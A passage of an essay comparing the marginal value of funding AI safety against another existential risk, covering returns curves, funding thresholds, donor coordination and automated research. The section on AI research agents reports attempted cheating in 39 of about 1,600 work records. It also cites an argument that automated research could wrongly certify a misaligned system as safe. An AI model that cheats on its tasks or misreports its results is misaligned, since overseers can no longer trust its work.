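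However, this η describes returns to annual spending when the stock of past discoveries is held fixed. A field that spends fifty times as much each year has usually used up more of its easy ideas. If both fields have spent at their present rates for the same number of years, crowding and depletion together bring η back to 1 for percentage gains. The lower η fits two fields that have made equal progress but now spend different amounts.

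A sudden increase in funding offers a more direct test. *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) studies the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget around the turn of the century. It compares scientists who won their first R01, the agency's main research grant, before the increase with similar scientists who hadn't yet won one, and does the same for scientists who won their first R01 towards the end of the increase. The two groups together contain 14,547 scientists.

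The later winners published 14% fewer papers in the five years after the award, and those papers drew 16% fewer citations and scored 9% lower on a measure of novelty. The average annual grant had grown by 16% in the meantime, and adjusting for project budgets makes the declines 20%, 21% and 10%. Lerchenmueller found little sign that the agency was picking worse projects. Instead, the most capable scientists moved to safer and more ordinary research once money was easier to get, and their output fell 1.7 to 3 times as much as other scientists' output.

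These declines are per scientist, so they don't show that the extra money reduced total output. Suppose the doubled budget paid for twice as many grants, each producing 14% fewer papers. Total output would rise by 72%, giving an η of about 0.2. If each grant also cost 16% more, the budget would pay for fewer grants, total output would rise by 48%, and η would be about 0.4. These conversions are rough because they apply the result for first-time winners to every grant and treat all papers as equal, but they suggest that returns fell more slowly than on a logarithmic curve, at least over one doubling.

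In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed 92 papers on grant size, 24 of which had data on how the size of funding relates to research performance. Most of the empirical studies found stagnant or diminishing returns above some threshold, which varied by field and country. Almost half of the 92 papers cover medical research, and more than half concern the United States and Canada.

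Aagaard and colleagues reviewed only what happens when individuals or groups receive more money. They deliberately left out studies of disciplines, institutions and countries, although people sometimes cite findings like theirs as evidence about whole fields. A field can also grow by adding groups. If funders can always find another group as good as the last, doubling the field's budget doubles its output, and η is 0 for the field no matter how quickly returns diminish within each group. The review is therefore more useful for deciding how to divide money within a field. It is relevant to choosing between fields mainly when good new groups are so scarce that extra money has to go to existing ones.

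### Rescher's logarithmic principle

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that scientific research as a whole has logarithmic returns, with the number of first-rate results growing only with the logarithm of total output. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this against counts of authors and publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Because the test follows disciplines over decades, it is more relevant to a comparison of fields than the studies of grants are.

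The data fit the principle except in the early phases of the two disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. As Rescher's principle implies, higher-quality output also grew more slowly. But the fit was loose, and the relation between added manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly over time, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science advances in cycles. In mathematics, returns were constant or increasing when measured by new formulas, theorems and axioms, so here too the answer depends on the scale of measurement, even within a single discipline.

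The square-root phase could matter for a small field. If both risks share a curve with η = 0.5 up to $200 million and η = 1 after that, the slope at $40 million is 22 times the slope at $2,000 million. The next dollar is then worth 2.2 times as much on the other risk, instead of 5 times. If the early phase lasted until $1,000 million, the next dollar would be worth the same in both fields. Nobody knows where such a phase would end for research on existential risk, and counts of nineteenth-century physicists can't be converted into dollars.

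The next table lists the values of η that these studies imply. Most are conversions from results reported in other forms.

| Evidence | What counts as output | Implied η | Next dollar at a risk ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1930–2015 (Davidson) | Percentage gains | 1 | Other risk, by 5 to 1 |
| US productivity, 1930–2015 (Davidson) | Absolute gains | 0.58 | About level |
| Crowding within a year (Davidson) | Research progress | 0.25 (0 to 0.6) | AI safety, by 3.8 to 1 |
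| NIH budget doubling (Lerchenmueller) | Papers | 0.2 to 0.4 | AI safety, by 2 or 4 to 1 |
| Mature disciplines (Wagner-Döbler) | First-rate contributions | 1 | Other risk, by 5 to 1 |
| Young disciplines (Wagner-Döbler) | First-rate contributions | 0.5 | AI safety, by 1.4 to 1 |

With a risk ratio of 10, the break-even steepness of 0.59 falls in the middle of the measured range, so the evidence doesn't show which cause should get the next dollar. With a risk ratio of 100, it is 1.18, above every value in the table, so the next dollar should go to AI safety. An η of 1 is still a reasonable default for cumulative spending, since the theoretical arguments and the longest historical series both support it. But the other measurements are all lower, so a donor who wants to be cautious about the default should mostly test smaller values.

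When η is uncertain, averaging over its possible values can favor either field, depending on which field's returns the donor takes as known. Suppose η is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, and the risk ratio is 10. A donor who knows what a million dollars achieves in the small field and extrapolates to AI safety gets an expected slope there that is 20% of the small field's, so the next dollar is worth twice as much in AI safety. A donor who knows what a million dollars achieves in AI safety and extrapolates to the small field gets an expected slope there that is 26 times as steep as AI safety's, so the next dollar is worth 2.6 times as much on the other risk. Both calculations are correct, so a donor who is unsure about η has to decide which field's results are better known before taking an average.

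### What economic models assume

Economists have begun to ask how much society should spend on AI safety. Their models require a returns curve, which they choose themselves because they lack the data to estimate one.

Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of research productivity, uses an exponential curve. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the risk that remains after total spending of x is

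(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending equal to a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. These are assumptions, and Jones varies them widely. In slides from August 2025, Jones called the case for large spending "incomplete so far" without an answer to how effective mitigation is.

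With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations count for nothing. If a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the figure drops to 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the figure is also lower, at 12.5%, because less money is then enough. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, it is best to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main parameters at random from wide ranges. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of GDP a year. It was best to spend at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but nothing in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

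Jones equates a third of 1% of GDP with $100 billion, so the $2,000 million already spent on AI safety in the running example is about one fifteen-thousandth of a year's GDP. Over that range, Jones's exponential curve is practically a straight line and η is practically 0. If the same curve applied to the other risk, the next dollar would be worth ten times as much in AI safety. But Jones's baseline also implies that the $2,000 million removes only about 0.002% of the risk, far less than a logarithmic curve would imply with any plausible gain per doubling. An exponential curve is convenient for studying national budgets, but it doesn't allow for the cheap early opportunities that make a small field attractive, so it shouldn't be used to argue that there aren't any.

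Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid an AI catastrophe even if its probability were low, and they conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety research. Willingness to pay measures how much a given reduction in risk is worth, so it belongs with the size of the risk in the comparison. A high figure is a reason to care about AI risk, but it isn't evidence that the next dollar would reduce it.

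Two papers by the economist Li Gan say more about how safety research responds to resources. Both model an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. In Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the speed at which the company learns about safety is

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%),

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research and 1 is the speed at the usual share of 5%. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since the company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has square-root returns, or η = 0.5. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and putting all the company's computing power into safety research speeds it up only 2.7 times.

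The square root is an assumption. Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. To set the overall productivity of safety research, Gan used a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% under strict regulation. Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity that would produce this drop.

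The conclusions depend on these choices. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any advance by more than 12 months. No policy can guarantee both unless the productivity of safety research is at least 57% of its fitted value, and the policy Gan constructs works only if it is at least 69%. A regulator therefore can't guarantee both if research might be only half as productive as the worked example suggests.

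In the companion paper, Gan varies how steeply returns diminish when comparing whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. With square-root returns, capability research is the better source only if customers will end up with less than 63.5% of computing power once the most advanced model is finished. Replacing the square root with a power of 0.2, which raises η from 0.5 to 0.8, raises that threshold to 95%. Customers would get exactly 95% if they could use all the computing power that capability research no longer needed. In that case, square-root returns clearly favor taking computing power from customers, but with a power of 0.2 the two sources are equally good. In the running example, the same change would take the next dollar from being worth 1.4 times as much in AI safety to being worth 2.3 times as much in work on the other risk.

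Gan also tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the ten of thirteen possibilities where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. This suggests that uncertainty about how productive safety research is matters little in those cases. But the regulator already knows how quickly returns to safety computing diminish, and a donor choosing between fields does not.

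## Critical mass: when little is achieved below a threshold

A bill with 49 votes out of 100 fails, just like a bill with 10. If most of a field's value depends on passing a threshold like this, the field needs a critical mass of effort, and the first $40 million spent on it may not have improved safety at all. No single steepness η can describe such a field, because the slope of its returns curve is close to zero below the threshold, very high around it, and close to zero again above it.

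### What makes a field need a minimum size

*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, calls cases like this "clustered value problems". Work on them achieves little or nothing until the last part is done. Its examples include eliminating an infectious disease, developing a vaccine or cold fusion, and designing a safe AI, if any small error could be catastrophic. The essay treats clustering as a matter of degree, which seems right, since a nearly eliminated disease kills fewer people than a common one, even though it can come back.

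Institutions and laws can have thresholds too. An inspectorate for a weapons treaty needs legal authority, laboratories and trained staff, and with only two of the three it might never catch a violation. A campaign for a law needs a majority, although one that falls short sometimes gets a weaker law.

The work of starting a field creates a milder kind of threshold. *A cause can be too neglected* takes its examples from animal welfare, where almost nobody works on baitfish or rodents fed to pet snakes. The first people to take up such a cause have to build the knowledge from scratch, staff an organisation entirely with beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Some of this is easier if they can draw on expertise from a neighbouring field.

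A field has a critical mass only if most of its value depends on the same threshold. Many separate thresholds add up to a smooth returns curve, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field.

### Known and uncertain thresholds

Suppose everyone knows that work on the other risk will succeed once total spending reaches $200 million. If $40 million has been spent so far, the next dollar achieves nothing. The same is true of every later dollar until the one that brings the total to $200 million, which removes the whole risk.

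*Against neglectedness* argues instead that somebody has to do all the work, so every unit of effort counts equally and diminishing returns are "largely irrelevant". Each $1 million would then get credit for 1/200 of a 1% risk, or 0.005 percentage points. This average helps a funder decide whether the whole project is worth $200 million, but it overstates the value of a gift that won't affect whether the project is finished.

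If others will certainly finish the job, an extra gift brings the finish forward. Suppose the field spends $10 million a year, and finishing the work would end a 1% risk spread evenly over a century. An extra $10 million completes the work a year early and removes 0.01 percentage points of risk. So the next dollar can still have value even when the threshold is known, provided the field's funding is secure.

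Usually nobody knows where the threshold is. The slope f′(S) is then the threshold's probability density at current spending, which is the chance that the next dollar crosses the threshold.

Economists study the same problem as a game between contributors. In the model in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride 2004), a contribution makes no difference if the total falls short anyway or would be high enough without it. It changes the outcome only if it is pivotal, meaning that the total reaches the threshold because of it. A player should therefore contribute when the chance of being pivotal is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of success. For a donor, the cost is whatever the money would have achieved elsewhere.

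### The running example with thresholds

Suppose AI safety's threshold is log-uniform between $100 million and $100 billion. At $2 billion in spending, the next $1 million has a 0.0072% chance of crossing it. The other risk's threshold is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of $200 million, five times what that field has spent. The standard deviation of the logarithm measures uncertainty about the threshold. If it is 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the threshold is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If it is 0.3, there is the same chance that the threshold is within a factor of 1.35.

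| Standard deviation (log scale) | Two-thirds range for the threshold | Chance that the next $1m crosses it | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $148m to $270m | 0.000002% | AI safety, by about 39,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | $121m to $330m | 0.011% | AI safety, by 6.5 to 1 |
| 1 | $74m to $544m | 0.27% | Other risk, by 3.8 to 1 |
| 1.6 | $40m to $991m | 0.38% | Other risk, by 5.2 to 1 |
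| 3 | $10m to $4,017m | 0.29% | Other risk, by 4.0 to 1 |

The median threshold is the same in every row, so the answer depends only on how sure experts are of it. The two fields tie at a standard deviation of about 0.65, where the two-thirds range extends a factor of 1.9 either side of the median. A small donor should give to AI safety if experts know the threshold more precisely than that, and to the other field if they know it less precisely, because there is then a reasonable chance that the threshold is just above $40 million.

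Very wide uncertainty reduces the chance again, because it spreads the probability over amounts far from $40 million. McBride similarly found that wider uncertainty increases contributions when success is valuable enough relative to the cost of contributing, and reduces them when it isn't.

The narrow case also depends on the threshold being the only source of value. Suppose ordinary work could remove a fifth of the other risk, with logarithmic returns as steep as those in AI safety. That work alone would make the next dollar worth as much there as in AI safety, because the next dollar would be worth five times as much if returns were logarithmic for the whole of the other risk. Before rejecting a small field for being below its critical mass, a donor should check whether it has useful work to fund below that threshold.

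### The trouble with point estimates

If the difficulty of an all-or-nothing problem could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, an extra push to solve it will probably either fall short or turn out to be unnecessary. The researcher Fin Moorhouse uses this point to criticise a common argument for working on such problems. The argument is that a solution would be hugely valuable and the world isn't quite on track to find one, but a focused extra push would be enough, so almost the whole value of the solution is at stake in the push. This treats a best guess about the problem's difficulty as certain.

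For example, suppose a gift of $300 million would take total spending on AI safety to $2,300 million. Under the log-uniform distribution, the gift has only a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, so it reduces the 10% risk by 0.2 percentage points in expectation. Somebody who guessed that the threshold was $2,200 million would conclude that the gift removes the entire risk, overstating its value about fiftyfold.

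Moorhouse doubts that many people make the mistake this openly, but worries that they overestimate the chance that their own community's effort will be decisive. He recommends "moderate fatalism", accepting that one's contribution probably won't make the difference while recognising that a small chance can still justify it. He also contrasts a problem like Fermat's last theorem, whose difficulty nobody could have guessed in advance, with building a railway, where a point estimate does much less harm because planners know the cost to within a factor of two or three.

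A point estimate can also make a gift look worse than it is. If the best guess for the other risk's threshold is $200 million, a $10 million gift seems useless because it leaves the field $150 million short. With a standard deviation of 1, however, the gift has a 2.9% chance of crossing the threshold and is worth four times as much as the same gift to AI safety. So uncertainty lowers the value of a gift that would just reach the best guess, which is the case Moorhouse has in mind, but it can raise the value of one that would fall far short.

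### Why small and large donors can rightly differ

In the narrow case, the next dollar for the other risk is almost worthless, but a large gift isn't. The table shows the expected reduction in risk from a gift, in percentage points.

| Gift | Other risk, standard deviation 0.3 | Other risk, standard deviation 1 | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| $100m | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
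| $160m | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| $300m | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| $1,000m | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

A gift of $300 million raises the other field's funding to $340 million, which gives it a 96% chance of crossing the threshold. The gift does nearly five times as much good there as in AI safety. A donor with $10 million and a donor with $300 million can therefore agree about every fact and still give to different fields. The other risk becomes the better choice once the gift reaches about $86 million. A donor with $1,000 million should divide it, because giving $300 million to the other risk and $700 million to AI safety would remove 1.4 points, more than giving it all to either field.

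If success would be easy to recognise, the large donor can pay in stages and stop when the field succeeds. The $300 million commitment would then cost about $167 million on average, making it an even better bargain.

Money alone may not be enough, though. A commenter under *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If the gift attracts no new people, it multiplies funding by 8.5 but effective resources by only 2.9. That is equivalent to taking a field whose talent grows in step with its funding from $40 million to $117 million, and the chance of crossing the threshold is about 4% instead of 96%. A large donor should find out whether the field can hire before trying to fund a critical mass.

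Small donors can sometimes get the returns of a large gift by entering a donor lottery, in which many people pay into a pool and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. Carl Shulman recommends these lotteries in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. A donor with $1,000 can buy a 1 in 100 chance of allocating $100,000, and if they win, they can enter a larger lottery. Shulman's main reason is that only the winner has to spend time on research, but a winner can also fund projects with a large minimum size. In the running example, a donor with $10,000 would need a 1 in 30,000 chance of allocating $300 million. The expected value per dollar would be the same as for the large donor. However, Shulman thinks the best size for a donor is between $100,000 and $100 million, and only the top of that range reaches $86 million.

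Delegation is simpler. A small donor can give to a project that a large foundation already supports and ask the foundation to reduce its own grant by the same amount. The foundation then has more to spend on whatever it thinks best, which might include a $300 million programme.

### Pledges that depend on other people's gifts

Without a lottery or a foundation, small donors face a coordination problem. In the narrow case, the next dollar is worth more on the other risk than in AI safety only while the other risk's total funding is between about $97 million and $346 million. That total stays at $40 million if everyone gives one dollar at a time to the best cause, but if enough donors moved together, it would grow to about $346 million and nobody would regret their gift. McBride's game can have the same two outcomes, with either nobody contributing because nobody else does, or contributions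 going past the most likely position of the threshold.

Donors can coordinate by each pledging to give only if total pledges reach a target, say $300 million, and to keep the money for AI safety otherwise. This removes the risk of giving to a programme that never reaches critical mass. A donor whose pledge completes the target makes the whole $300 million programme possible. Even if others would have reached the target without a donor's pledge, that donor's money does about 1.1 times as much good as it would in AI safety.

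Donors may still hold back and hope that others will reach the target. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) describes a scheme that gives them a reason to pledge. If the total misses the target, the organiser refunds every contribution and divides a bonus among the contributors in proportion to their pledges. When people value the project at more than its cost plus the bonus, every stable outcome (in which no one would do better by changing their own pledge) reaches the target exactly, so the organiser never pays the bonus. But according to *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019), people all wait until just before the deadline because the bonus doesn't depend on when they contribute, and in practice projects go unfunded.

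These schemes assume that the organiser knows how much money is needed. If the threshold is uncertain, donors also have to agree on a target. In the narrow case, a target of $160 million would leave a 50% chance that the field still fell short after everyone had paid.

Laboratory games suggest that uncertainty about the threshold is a serious obstacle. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten had to contribute enough tokens to avert a shared loss. When players knew that the threshold was 150 tokens, 80% of groups succeeded. Only 40% did when it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and none did when the range was 140 to 160 or at two wider ranges. Players could announce how much they meant to give, but these pledges were not binding.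 In experiments of this kind, people facing an uncertain threshold usually give less than they pledged. Binding pledges would prevent at least that shortfall.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty about the threshold did the most harm when players didn't know the probabilities, as donors usually don't. Groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. A foundation could do the same by making the first large pledge. The comparison with philanthropy is imperfect because players keep whatever they don't contribute, whereas a donor who holds back usually gives the money to another cause.

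### What failed effort says about the threshold

The threshold distributions used so far are ones that people might have chosen before any work began. The Global Priorities Project's correction for past spending that hasn't solved the problem again helps AI safety more than the other risk. The log-uniform distribution gave AI safety a 43% chance of success by the time spending reached $2,000 million. If the problem is still unsolved and AI risk is still 10%, the next dollar there is worth 1.8 times as much as it was before the correction. The other risk's lead falls from a factor of 3.8 to a factor of 2.3 in the wide case, and its advantage for the $300 million gift falls from a factor of nearly 5 to a factor of 2.7.

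When people are confident about the threshold, spending without success raises the chance that the next dollar will bring success. In the narrow case, the next $1 million has almost no chance of success at $40 million. If the field reached $200 million without succeeding, the chance would be 1.3%, and at $340 million it would be 2.1%. Building a railway is similar, since each mile of track laid leaves less to lay.

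But a field that had spent $340 million without success would also have reason to doubt the estimate. Suppose there was a 10% chance at the start that no amount of money would work. Failure at $340 million would raise that chance to 74%, and the next $1 million would have a 0.5% chance of success instead of 2.1%. How much failure should change beliefs depends on how likely the effort was to succeed if success was possible. A reader of the Global Priorities Project paper imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible and lowers that to 10% after working for some time without success. The engineer's numbers are consistent only if that much work would succeed about two times in three if the design were possible.

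Failure can also mean that people tried the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can spend resources to think up new approaches to a problem, each of which may be valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The model has no threshold, so effort doesn't bring success closer the way laying track brings a railway closer to completion.

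In one of Wu's illustrations, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and three in four approaches are valid. A valid approach takes an average of one unit of effort to solve a hard problem and half a unit to solve an easy one. After one unit of failed effort on a single approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. After four units it falls back to 51%, because by then the approach is almost certainly flawed, and a flawed approach fails however easy the problem is.

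Five units of failed effort on one approach are therefore almost no evidence of how hard the problem is. If the solver had instead spent one unit on each of five approaches and all had failed, the probability that the problem is hard would be 88%. So total spending is a poor measure of how discouraged a donor should be. If most of the $2,000 million spent on AI safety had gone to one research programme that failed, other programmes could still be promising, but the failure would be much worse news if the money had paid for serious attempts at many unrelated ideas.

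Whether to keep trying new approaches to a problem that may be hard depends on whether "hard" means slow to solve or impossible. Wu proves that if it means slow, the solver should never stop adding new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. Each time the existing approaches fail for long enough, the solver comes to suspect that they were all flawed and becomes more optimistic about the problem again. If "hard" means impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying. A donor should give up sooner than Wu's solver, who pays to start new approaches but not to continue old ones, because a donor pays for all the work and has other risks to fund.

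Under the best policy, the solver also returns to old approaches. In the same illustration, the solver spends 1.06 units of effort on the first approach and then 1.06 on the second, then divides a little more between them before starting a third. Failure on the second approach suggests that the problem is hard, which makes it more likely that the first approach was valid and only needed longer. If the solver knew from the start how hard the problem was, they would never go back. For a donor, this is a reason to consider reviving an abandoned line of research before paying to set up a new one. It doesn't justify valuing the field more highly than before, because the expected rate of success on the first approach still falls with every failure on the second.

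## Increasing returns: when each dollar makes the next worth more

Returns can rise gradually as well as at a threshold. If a field's first $10 million pays for training and laboratories and builds a reputation, the second $10 million may achieve more than the first. The steepness η is then below 0, and a small field has a low slope because it is small. A logarithmic curve implies the opposite.

### Specialisation, fixed costs and learning

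80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that a small organisation can gain more from letting staff specialise than it loses by taking on slightly worse projects. In a one-person organisation, the same person does the research, the fundraising and the accounts, while in a team of five, each person can do what they are best at. The fifth employee can therefore add more than the fourth, although donors commonly assume the opposite because earlier staff took the best opportunities.

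Fixed costs also create increasing returns. Registering a charity takes about as much effort whatever its size, and an aircraft with 200 passengers needs no more pilots than one with 100. Shared research tools, such as datasets, cost the same to build whether ten people use them or a thousand.

A fixed cost can make the average return rise with spending even when the marginal return is constant. Suppose a laboratory costs $20 million to build, and each $1 million of experiments then removes 0.002 percentage points of risk. Counting the cost of the laboratory, the average reduction per million dollars is 0.0007 points after $10 million of experiments and 0.0017 after $100 million. The average keeps rising towards 0.002, but each additional million spent on experiments always removes 0.002 points. A donor who gives after the laboratory is built therefore faces constant returns and should ignore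 the construction cost.

Learning can raise the marginal return. Feng, in an essay on when neglectedness misleads, gives solar power as an example, because each installation makes later ones cheaper and encourages people to build the grid storage and charging stations that make solar power more useful. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, yet solar panels supply only about 7% of the world's electricity, so additional money may still have high returns even in a crowded field.

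If learning cuts the cost of the next unit by about 21% with each doubling of completed work, total output grows in proportion to spending to the power 1.5, and the output from each extra dollar grows with the square root of spending (η = −0.5). Manufacturing can behave like this because every panel does much the same job. Researchers working on a risk have to keep finding new jobs to do, so a cheaper experiment may also be less useful.

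### Recruits who bring recruits

Returns can increase when a new researcher attracts others or a new donor persuades friends. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. When 80,000 Hours examined it, it had about 1,000 pledges and five staff. Pledges had grown by about 100% in 2014, and the cost of each new member was falling. 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to social proof, since persuading the first 1% of students at a university seems harder than persuading the next 1%.

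When recruits bring in other recruits, returns increase only if recruiting gets easier as the field grows. If every recruit brings in half a recruit on average, spending that recruits one person eventually produces two (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). This doubles the value of every recruiting dollar but doesn't make later dollars worth more than earlier ones. If each recruit instead brought in 0.2 others when the field was small and 0.5 later, the multiplier would rise from 1.25 to 2, and the same recruiting budget would achieve 60% more.

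Recruits also have to be able to do useful work. If a field has more applicants than experienced supervisors, the next applicant adds little, even if recruiting them was cheap.

### AI systems that do part of the research

In 2026, AI systems did safety research that people would otherwise have done. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people overseeing AI systems smarter than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers closed 23% of it in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

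The best method carried over well to mathematics (94%) but less well to coding (47%). The second-best method worsened coding performance. When Anthropic tried the best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

A second study, in August, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattering the user. Anthropic found that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the problem. On deception it closed 85%, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had no more than eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison favours Claude. Claude Sonnet 5 also closed 65% of the gap in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 60 hours. After Anthropic's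 full safety training, the released version had closed 72%.

These results support a large fall in the cost of some safety research, but they don't show increasing returns to spending. If AI companies keep improving their models whatever safety funders do, next year's dollar will buy more research whether the field is large or small. This shifts the whole returns curve up over time but doesn't make it bend upward as spending grows. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that speeding up the automation of safety experiments doesn't seem like a priority, because the abilities it requires overlap so heavily with those needed for AI research in general.

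Adding more agents may even bring diminishing returns. In the April experiment, Anthropic pointed each agent in a slightly different direction. When it didn't, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed against flattery used the same published technique.

People also still do the work that has no score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind the August study, chose its problems partly because they already had public tests. It contrasts them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that human researchers still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI research agents in creating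 new tests, and found that people remain pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas.

If half of a field's costs go on work that AI can do almost for free, and the other half must grow in step with that work, output per dollar can at most double. Anthropic's researchers expect designing good tests to become the main obstacle. Anthropic also argues that a general solution to training strong models with weak teachers would let automated researchers move on to problems without a clear score. That prospect is the best case for increasing returns in AI safety specifically, because some of today's safety spending would then make later safety spending more productive.

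The case against it is that more output could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Agents that share training data and weights tend to make the same mistakes, and the connections between those mistakes are harder to spot when there are more studies. The August study found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of agents' work. That rate is low, but somebody still has to keep checking.

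Other fields will get some of the same help. Cotton-Barratt expects automating conceptual research (work on what to aim for and how to measure it) to benefit several high-priority areas as well as AI safety. If AI doubles the productivity of research on both AI safety and another risk, the comparison between them doesn't change. Safety experiments probably gain more than average because they run on computers and often produce a score, while work on other risks can depend on recruiting patients for a vaccine trial or getting governments to sign a treaty.

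With logarithmic returns, the other risk leads by 5 to 1 in the running example. To reverse that, AI would have to multiply the productivity of safety research by more than five times the factor for the other field. If AI didn't help the other field, it would have to take over more than 80% of safety work, measured by cost.

### Why a field can stay on the rising part

In a competitive market, firms rarely have increasing returns for long. A company whose cost per unit falls as it grows can expand, undercut its rivals and take their customers. It stops when further growth no longer lowers that cost, unless it has taken the whole market first. Economists therefore expect competitive firms to face constant or diminishing returns.

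Charities lack most of this pressure. A charity with increasing returns would have to discover that it had them, raise money to expand before it had better results to show, and then use those results to persuade donors to switch to it. A few well-informed donors might do so, but many choose causes for other reasons. The people who benefit usually don't pay, so they can't move their money to a better charity. 80,000 Hours points out that fundraising is so inefficient that a charity won't necessarily grow to the size at which returns diminish. A whole field faces even less pressure to grow, since nobody owns it or can borrow against its future success.

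Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, explains how increasing returns undermine the usual shortcut of judging a cause by how neglected it is. "Neglected" can mean that promising projects still lack funding, that the rest of society cares about a cause less than the donor does, or that few people and dollars are at work on it. A donor needs to know the first, but the other two are easier to measure. Oesterheld argues that to estimate the value of the next dollar from a spending figure, a donor has to allow for returns curves that differ in both scale and shape.

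Oesterheld expects many causes to have increasing returns at first, because of learning and specialisation. He guesses that the first $10,000 in most causes is spent on setting priorities, organising, and projects that later turn out to be poor choices (quoted under *A cause can be too neglected*). That is tiny compared with the $40 million in the running example, so his guess supports increasing returns early on but is not evidence that an established field still has them.

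*A cause can be too neglected* compares starting a new cause with adding money to a familiar one, such as suicide hotlines. A donor looking for better value could fund hotlines in poorer countries, where they cost less to run, and avoid most of the start-up work. The essay advises filling gaps in existing causes before creating many new ones, though it calls start-up costs only a minor argument against new work.

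The discussion below the essay applies this to AI. It quotes an interview in which the philosopher Will MacAskill considers war between great powers, a danger he thinks may matter as much as AI. People lose interest because they can't see what to do about it, and MacAskill takes this as evidence of an S-shaped curve, in which a field must first spend money working out where it can contribute. Effective altruists had already done this for AI, and he gives that as a reason to keep concentrating on it, along with AI's rapid growth. He still wanted some people to investigate other causes.

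AI safety has already paid the cost, but it could now be on either the steep middle part of the curve or the flatter part beyond it. In 2021, one commenter placed it at the far left of the graph, arguing that nobody was building dangerous AI yet and that research papers only informed more papers. That argument is weaker now that researchers can test safety methods on capable systems, but moving further right on the graph would also eventually bring diminishing returns.

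### How long the rise lasts

80,000 Hours expects increasing returns mainly inside organisations. In its guide to comparing problems, it is unsure whether whole problem areas have them even at very small scales, because early work on an unexplored problem also shows whether more is worth doing. The first $1 million could be a good investment even if it doesn't reduce any risk itself, as long as it leads other donors to a much better use for the next $100 million.

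A field can grow by adding organisations as well as research groups. Its overall returns then stay roughly constant until it runs out of good projects or good staff, even if every organisation has an S-shaped returns curve.

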